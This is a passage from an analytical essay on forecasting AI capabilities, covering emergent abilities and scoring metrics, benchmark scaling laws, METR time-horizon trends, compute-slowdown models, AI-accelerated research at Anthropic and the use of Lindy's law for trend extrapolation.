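| 0.96 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
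| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |

As scale increases, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a flawless answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this effect because a model with some ability may still score zero. At an accuracy of 0.90 per token, for example, a model has about a 60 per cent chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. With many more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The team also made image networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

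This is good evidence that many published jumps reflect how answers were scored. The jumps can still matter, because a program with one wrong token in 50 may not run, so a user may care only about flawless answers. Wei and colleagues had also found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this improvement didn't let anyone predict when the scores would rise.

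The choice of metric doesn't fully explain how sharply scores rise either. When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss on those tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.010. If that loss fell with compute C as C^(−1/6), like Liu and Gore's reducible loss, this would take about 1.3 million times the compute, and the score would climb slowly. For the score to jump within a tenfold increase in compute, the loss on those tokens has to fall much faster than the average loss on text, and the choice of metric can't explain that faster fall.

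### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the 2023 work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent at four increasing model sizes get an emergence score of only 8.5 on that formula. This is too low to count, even though the rise from 20 to 90 per cent looks like a jump.

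*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into two clusters, even when scored by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous measure. In such a case, chance partly decides whether a given model acquires the ability. A forecast should then give a probability of success, and a smooth average over many runs could hide the two clusters.

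Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on some tests jumped at a particular loss rather than at a particular model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same scores whenever they had the same loss. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were general exams and mathematical word problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

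For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This continuous quantity also began to rise only below the threshold. The Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, started improving earlier. Du and colleagues reply that the score can improve without the model getting better at the task.

If this holds more widely, a developer can use a scaling law to predict how much compute a model needs to reach the threshold. But nobody knows where the threshold is until some model has crossed it. The value of 2.2 is also specific to this text and vocabulary, so other developers can't assume it applies to their models.

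### Predicting benchmark scores

Some developers have nevertheless predicted scores before training a large model. Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using runs with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems can get worse with scale even when the average improves smoothly.

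Taking logarithms undoes the distortion in the 50-token example. The chance of a flawless answer is e raised to the power of −50 times the loss per token, so its negative logarithm is 50 times that loss. If the loss on the answer falls as a power law, the negative logarithm does too.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, use a similar formula for the average score Q on a test:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here α is an exponent that depends on the test. If α = 1/6, for example, a score of 1 per cent would rise to 4, 12, 23, 37, 51 and 63 per cent with successive tenfold increases in compute. Under the formula, scores approach 100 per cent as compute grows. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first subtract the score expected from guessing. The derivation for a single answer doesn't strictly carry over to an average over questions of different difficulty, and they say they have no mechanism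 to explain the fit.

They compared this formula with two-step methods, which predict loss from compute and then the score from loss. Meta used a method of this kind for Llama 3, with the loss on the correct answers as the intermediate step. The Apple team fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of larger models:

| Method | Average relative error |
|---|---|
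| Power law from compute to score | 2.0% |
| Broken power law from compute to score | 2.7% |
| Compute to loss, then an S-curve to score | 6.4% |
| Compute to loss, then a straight line to score | 6.7% |

Small errors in the predicted loss become larger errors in the score. The direct method was less accurate in another comparison in the same paper, where its error averaged 4.7 per cent over 12 tests and ranged from 0.6 per cent on science questions to 13 per cent on a coding test. The largest models also used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's.

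Whether test results followed the power law depended on the training text. When the team trained models only on general web pages, results on eight tests still followed it, but scores on coding and mathematics stayed near chance. The loss on web text could therefore fall exactly as predicted while the model learned almost nothing about programming.

### How often scores follow a simple trend

Researchers who publish a successful forecast may have chosen tests that behave well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores improved smoothly as loss fell on all 46 tests from an earlier study. They did so on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores either fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

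The 39 per cent figure depends on which tests and models one includes. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a test with a sudden rise counted as irregular even if an S-curve would fit it. They also found that a test could change category between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another, which was tested with a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a trend seemed to be missing from one set of models because they covered too narrow a range of loss.

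No single formula fits all these cases, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to make the forecasts. The network was trained on 9,504 records of how language models' test scores changed during training. Given a new model's scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens, the network predicts the later scores.

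Across 66 tests, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves that predict scores from average loss, even though the S-curves had the advantage of using the true later loss. The network also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and they contained it 77.6 per cent of the time.

This is among the best results so far, but the task was easier than OpenAI's. The network predicts the rest of a training run that has already started, so a developer can't use it to predict what a model a thousand times larger will be able to do. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on model families that differed in text, size or architecture as on new runs of familiar models.

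### What score a compute budget can buy

Forecasters can also use the scores of existing models. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used them to infer hidden variables that stand in for scale. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of finished models exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, this score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

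They then fitted this line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next few months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, and to a lesser extent in following instructions, too many new models exceeded the line. Developers were getting better mathematical results from the same pretraining compute.

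The two-point figure measures the gap between the share of models that exceeded the line and the share that was meant to, not how far their scores were from it. If 4 per cent of models exceeded a line meant for 2 per cent, the error would be only two points, even though that is twice the intended share. On this measure, a constant score that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues also tested new models only within the range of compute they had already fitted, so their result is better evidence that the relation is stable over several months than that it extrapolates to larger budgets.

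Models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the line on a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it in mathematics, where the later stages of training accounted for most of the difference. Pretraining compute may therefore continue to predict a finished model's knowledge for some time, but improvements in reinforcement learning can soon make a forecast of its mathematical ability out of date.

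### One relation or many

If scaling relations are laws that help predict capability, models with the same loss should have the same abilities. The experiments of Du and colleagues support this for a fixed body of text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the relation holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even vocabulary, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This makes the relation quite invariant by Woodward's standard.

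The summary reading can explain why models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, and why this depends on their having trained on the same text. Suppose a skill comes up once in a million tokens and lowers the loss on that token by 2. Learning it lowers the average loss by only two millionths, so two models could have the same loss to three decimal places and still differ in a couple of hundred such skills. But if they trained on the same text, they probably learned much the same skills in much the same order, and the average loss shows roughly how far each has got. A different mix of text changes the order, so models with the same loss can have different abilities.

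To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on some common text, and their choice of text can reverse which models do better on a test at equal loss. In the data that Lourie and colleagues re-examined in 2025, models trained on a collection called RedPajama did better on a conversational test than models trained on general web pages with the same loss on web text. When the researchers matched the models by their loss on computer code instead, the web-trained models did better.

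Hu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that average loss is enough to forecast capability. They trained one version of their forecaster on past scores alone and another on past scores plus the average probability given to the correct tokens. The version trained on scores alone was more accurate on eight of the ten tests they list separately. The full version, which uses the probability for each token, was the most accurate on nine of the ten. Loss contains information about later ability, but averaging it over all the text removes much of what a forecaster needs.

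Someone who treats the relations as fitted curves would have to check the forecast for each test separately. They would fit a curve to the scores of small models trained on the intended mix of text, use it to predict the score of a larger model, and apply the method at full scale only if the prediction held. This is expensive, and it fails for abilities that every small model lacks, because the small models all score at chance and there is no curve to fit.

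## Extrapolating capability against the calendar

When every small model scores at chance, a forecaster can still extend the trend in what each year's best models could do. Many public AI forecasts do this by plotting some measure of capability against model release dates, with no term for loss or compute.

The passing of time doesn't improve a model, and nobody can intervene on the date in Woodward's sense. A plot of capability against the date therefore summarises what people did in those years, such as buying chips, hiring researchers and finding better training methods. The trend should continue as long as those activities grow as they did before.

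### What Moore's law recorded

People argued about this for Moore's law long before they did for language models. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, pointed out that two descriptions fit the history of computer chips equally well. Computing power could double every eighteen months by the calendar, or for every eighteen months that engineers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Engineers have always worked at human speed, so we can't tell from past measurements which description is right.

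If chip engineers think faster, the same amount of engineering work takes less calendar time. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example he admitted was unrealistic, in which the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in chip speed would take eighteen months. The engineers would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in nine months, and the one after that in four and a half. An endless series of doublings would fit into three years. Physical limits would stop this, but the same record of past chips would have been followed by much faster progress.

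A reader, Tim Tyler, objected that chip engineers already used computers, so Moore's law already included the feedback. Another commenter added that the newest chips were too complex for anyone to simulate on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at modest extra cost. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to about nineteen if engineers used ten-year-old computers, and fall to about seventeen if they used computers from ten years in the future. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception.

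Neither side had figures from Intel, so both were guessing how strong the feedback was. The critics were right that a line through past doublings already includes whatever help computers gave, so a forecaster who adds that help again counts it twice. But the line includes only as much help as engineers had in those years, so it is a poor guide to what happens once machines do most of the engineering.

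In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky also distinguishes a single boost from one that compounds. If a person who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year, their yearly income is slightly higher, but their total earnings grow in a straight line. The total grows exponentially only if they keep reinvesting the payments. A better tool for researchers could have either effect, and the first year of data might look the same in both cases.

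*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a physical example of a trend that changed when its cause crossed a threshold. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each six-inch pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron led to, and he correctly predicted that after another twelve inches the number would keep climbing. Someone extrapolating only from the earlier pulls would have expected it to level off again.

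The neutron count in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, because each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more and a few of those emerged late. With the same average but no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's example shows that a smooth record doesn't rule out a threshold ahead. He doesn't claim that AI resembles a reactor, and he thinks researchers know far too little about intelligence to make a calculation like Fermi's.

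### The trends in 2026

The best-known calendar trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. No single test is easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for a current one, so METR combined three sets of tasks and graded each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). The shortest tasks are single steps in software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest take many hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

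METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for the period since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are about four months.

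These rates lead to very different forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a model needs 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, and ten doublings to reach about a thousand times its present horizon:

| Doubling time | Time to reach one working month | Time to reach a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 2.4 years |
| 4 months | 14 months | 3.3 years |
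| 196 days | 22 months | 5.4 years |

By comparison, if METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, each forecast date would move by only one doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, makes the same point about long-range forecasts.

The level of the time horizon is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks drawn at random from AI companies'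 internal work. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress.

METR has also run out of sufficiently long tasks. In 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so these tests can no longer show whether the trend is continuing.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index still has room to rise. It combines many benchmarks into one score by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch has estimated that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and in September 2026 it gave a figure of 14 points a year since September 2024.

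Newer evidence suggests a much faster rate inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's own version of the index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That figure includes models the company has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the data on public models alone are also consistent with a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

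Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several warnings from METR. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

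### A scale without equal units

Calling progress "steady", "accelerating" or "exponential" means comparing the sizes of steps, which requires a scale with equal units. A thermometer has equal units, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is as large as a rise from 30 to 40. There is no comparable reason to think that a rise from 135 to 150 on a capability index is as much improvement as a rise from 150 to 165.

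The spacing of models on the index depends on an assumed S-curve that relates a model's score on a test to the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. In the standard form of this curve, a rise in score from 50 to 73 per cent counts as one unit of capability, as does a rise from 73 to 88 or from 88 to 95. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. This would hardly change the order of the models, but it could turn a straight trend over time into a curved one.

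Each extra hour of time horizon isn't necessarily an equal gain in ability, even though all hours are the same length. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The increase over its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was larger in hours than all earlier progress in AI put together, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The choice of scale affects the forecast. Reaching 167 hours from 12 would take about 22 more increases of the same number of hours, but only three more of the same ratio. Changing the scale changes which continuation of the same results looks like a straight line. METR's plot uses ratios because a straight line fits the past horizons well on that scale, which is a good reason but an empirical one.

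Revenue shows the same ambiguity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. At 15 points a year, progress is linear on the index, while revenue grows exponentially, tenfold each year. People who describe AI progress as exponential may therefore agree on all the facts with people who describe it as steady, and simply be using a different measure.

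The objection also applies to the reported doubling of Anthropic's pace. If newer tests separate strong models more finely than older tests separated weak ones, part of the reported acceleration comes from the tests. The figure of 1.9 depends on the units, unlike METR's finding that AI helps with the company's research.

A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble by predicting something that matters in its own units, such as revenue, the cost of a finished program or the date on which a model will pass a named test. The forecaster still has to choose a curve, but a definite outcome can then show whether the forecast was wrong.

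### Splitting the line into its causes

Even with an agreed measure, the date is a proxy for several causes. Training compute, C, grows because companies spend more on training and better chips provide more computation per dollar. Researchers also find better algorithms and data, which let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Multiplying C by this efficiency gain gives the effective compute, the amount an older method would have needed for the same result. Forecasters often count reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as efficiency gains too, although those methods themselves require additional compute.

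Suppose that the index rises 15 points a year while compute grows 5-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. If the index tracks the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase is worth 15 / log₁₀(15), or about 12.8 points. Now let the growth of compute slow to 2-fold a year:

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute | Index points per year |
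|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 15 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | about 10 |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | about 6.5 |
| 2-fold | 7.5-fold | 15-fold | 15 |

Extending the line by date gives 15 points in every row. Over three years, this would predict a rise of 45 points, whereas the second row gives 30.

The answer also depends on how much of the past growth came from each cause. If efficiency had been growing 16-fold a year all along, effective compute would have grown 80-fold a year, and each tenfold increase would have added only 7.9 points. If compute growth then slowed to 2-fold a year, effective compute would still grow 32-fold, adding about 12 points a year. Both histories fit the 15-point trend, but they imply different gains after the slowdown.

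The effects of compute and efficiency are harder to separate than multiplying them implies. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. If that is typical of important inventions, some of what forecasters count as efficiency appears only because compute also grew, so slower growth in compute would reduce both terms. The third row shows how much this could matter.

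### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which efficiency does slow along with compute. It has three steps:

1. The time horizon is a power law in effective compute. Its growth rate is therefore a fixed multiple of the growth rate of training compute plus that of efficiency.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. Later improvements take more experiments than earlier ones, so over time the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.
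3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of that total, and halving one halves the other.

They combined this with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that growth then continued at the 2029–2030 rate. The projected compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this projection, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the plain trend. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

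To check the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where compute varies but the algorithms are nearly the same. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. When horizon was plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to lines with a common slope. These lines explained 91 per cent of the variation in horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after correcting for how each developer had divided compute between model size and data. The trend flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues accept that two families are not decisive evidence.

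This comparison doesn't test the second step, because it holds algorithms nearly constant, and the historical record can't test it either. From 2019 to 2025 compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, so any other steadily growing cause would fit about as well, as in the dispute over Moore's law. METR's original paper made the milder prediction that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

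The dates in the slowdown forecast are already obsolete because it starts from a doubling time of seven months. If the time horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, models would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent success by about the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The predicted delay could still apply to much longer tasks or higher reliability.

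The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. This is because it assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of algorithms. An extended version that includes human researchers gives the same result if their number grows in line with compute. But if AI systems can do the researchers' work, research labour may grow much faster than compute.

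### When AI speeds up the research

The AI Futures Project tries to include this feedback. Its model treats Epoch's index as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, as in the worked example. It then estimates how much AI speeds up research at each level of capability, and makes effective compute grow faster to match. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

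One milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its August update, the group estimated when this would arrive from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters. He put the current uplift at 2, and thought that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the amount above 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

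The present uplift is the weak point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists evidence ranging from a METR experiment that found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, to a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 would give 33 months, and starting from 4 would give 13. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he had guessed the inputs to each, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

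The METR report then showed that the model had underestimated the pace of progress. According to Infobae, METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from the findings that AI has sped up research progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of at least that much acceleration by November 2026.

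They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the reported acceleration, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because that made growing feedback look weaker. Simpler extrapolations of trends in research skill, automation and self-reported productivity gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

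Not everyone who accepts METR's findings agrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

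The forecast depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose the index now rises 30 points a year instead of 15. If AI tools gave a single boost, the index would rise 60 points over two years. If the rate doubled again in the second year, it would rise 90. METR found that researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous work plays a smaller part, though there are signs that its role will grow. That makes continued feedback plausible, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to measure its strength.

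In its original paper, METR expected AI research to be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours. The best measured horizon was at least 16 hours when Anthropic's acceleration became visible. Reasoning about causes gave a useful warning here that a line through the earlier points could not have given, even though the AI Futures Project's detailed model got the timing wrong.

### The case for extending the line

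Forecasters who reason about causes have often expected a trend to flatten long before it did. Scott Alexander collects examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), an essay about the saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, though he agrees that no growth lasts for ever. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that declines in national birth rates would ease, but the declines continued. Official forecasts repeatedly showed new solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing. In early 2026 a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model did much better than the team expected.

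Such calls are difficult for a mathematical reason. The usual S-curve starts as an exponential and falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, for example, the gap is 10 per cent. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as those of time horizons easily can, the slowdown can't be detected until the trend is about halfway to its ceiling, when less than one doubling remains. So the points on the chart are rarely enough to predict a plateau or rule one out.

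Alexander says the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. For example, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have predicted that nobody would pay to develop a faster kind of aircraft. Where people lack that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

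The reasoning assumes that an observer sees the trend at a random point in its life. If the scaling of language models began in 2019, the trend is seven years old. It will end within two years only if the observer is in the last two-ninths of its life, which has a probability of 22 per cent. The probability that it will end within seven years is 50 per cent. Alexander argues that anyone who confidently predicts an earlier plateau should have a model of the process and be able to say where the existing models go wrong.

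### How old a trend is

The list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early isn't a fair sample, because it leaves out those that predicted one correctly. Processor and aircraft speeds, for example, did level off. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader said that following fitted curves has a shaky record, and another replied by citing Moore's law, American economic output and solar panels. Neither counted all such forecasts, which would be necessary to settle the point.

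Lindy's law has a deeper problem, because its answer depends on which trend the forecaster has in mind:

| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling of language models since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth of time horizons since 2024 | nearly 3 years | about 40% |
| Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025 | about 1 year | about 67% |

These may all be parts of one process, but the rule gives a different forecast for each. The rule also covers any change of shape, including acceleration, so the 22 per cent isn't the chance of a plateau.

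The estimate from Lindy's law also depends on whether a trend's age is measured in years or in the amount of work behind it. Suppose that progress depends on the total work of AI researchers and that their number has doubled every two years since 2019. They would then do as much work in the next two years as in the previous seven, so measuring age by work reduces the median remaining life from seven years to about two. Astral Codex Ten's follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts that growing numbers of researchers speed up the arrival of new methods and treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. That is sensible, but it requires a view of what causes progress, so the law is no longer being applied in complete ignorance.

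The assumption of a random arrival may also fail if forecasters have evidence about how much longer a trend can last. A candle that has burned for five hours is unlikely to burn for another five if only a centimetre of wax is left. AI forecasters have a little evidence of this kind, since they can see spending plans and the construction of data centres. They know much less about how many better algorithms remain to be found.

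A reader of *all exponentials are eventually s curves* defended the exponential as a local model that isn't meant to predict the distant future. The reply was that people read such charts as if the growth had no end, and make foolish decisions as a result. Both points are reasonable, and the disagreement mostly disappears if the forecaster states how long the trend is expected to hold.

### When to use each method

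A plain trend line is the better choice for forecasting a year or so ahead if the causes of the trend have been growing steadily and nobody has specific information that one of them is about to change. It has few settings to adjust, so a forecaster can't easily steer it towards a favourite answer. Even if a cause does change, the error is small over short periods. In the worked example, a sharp slowdown in compute growth puts the line off by only about 5 points in the first year, which a few unusually strong or weak models could hide. After three years the gap is 15 points, equal to a full year of progress at the old rate.

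A model of the causes is better than a trend line against the date for longer forecasts, and whenever an important input is changing. In late 2026, at least two important inputs may be changing. AI systems seem to be doing a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. These changes have opposite effects on the pace of progress, and a trend line can't show which effect is stronger.

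Predicting the effects of a policy requires a causal model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. A government could not use a calendar trend to estimate what a limit on training compute would achieve, because the trend forecasts the same capability with or without the limit. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to study such limits.

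Anyone who predicts a bend should say which input will change, when, and by how much, so that others can check the forecast before any bend appears in the capability index. For example, if OpenAI's compute spending is still growing at its old rate in 2029, the slowdown forecast's premise will have been wrong, whatever the time horizons are by then.
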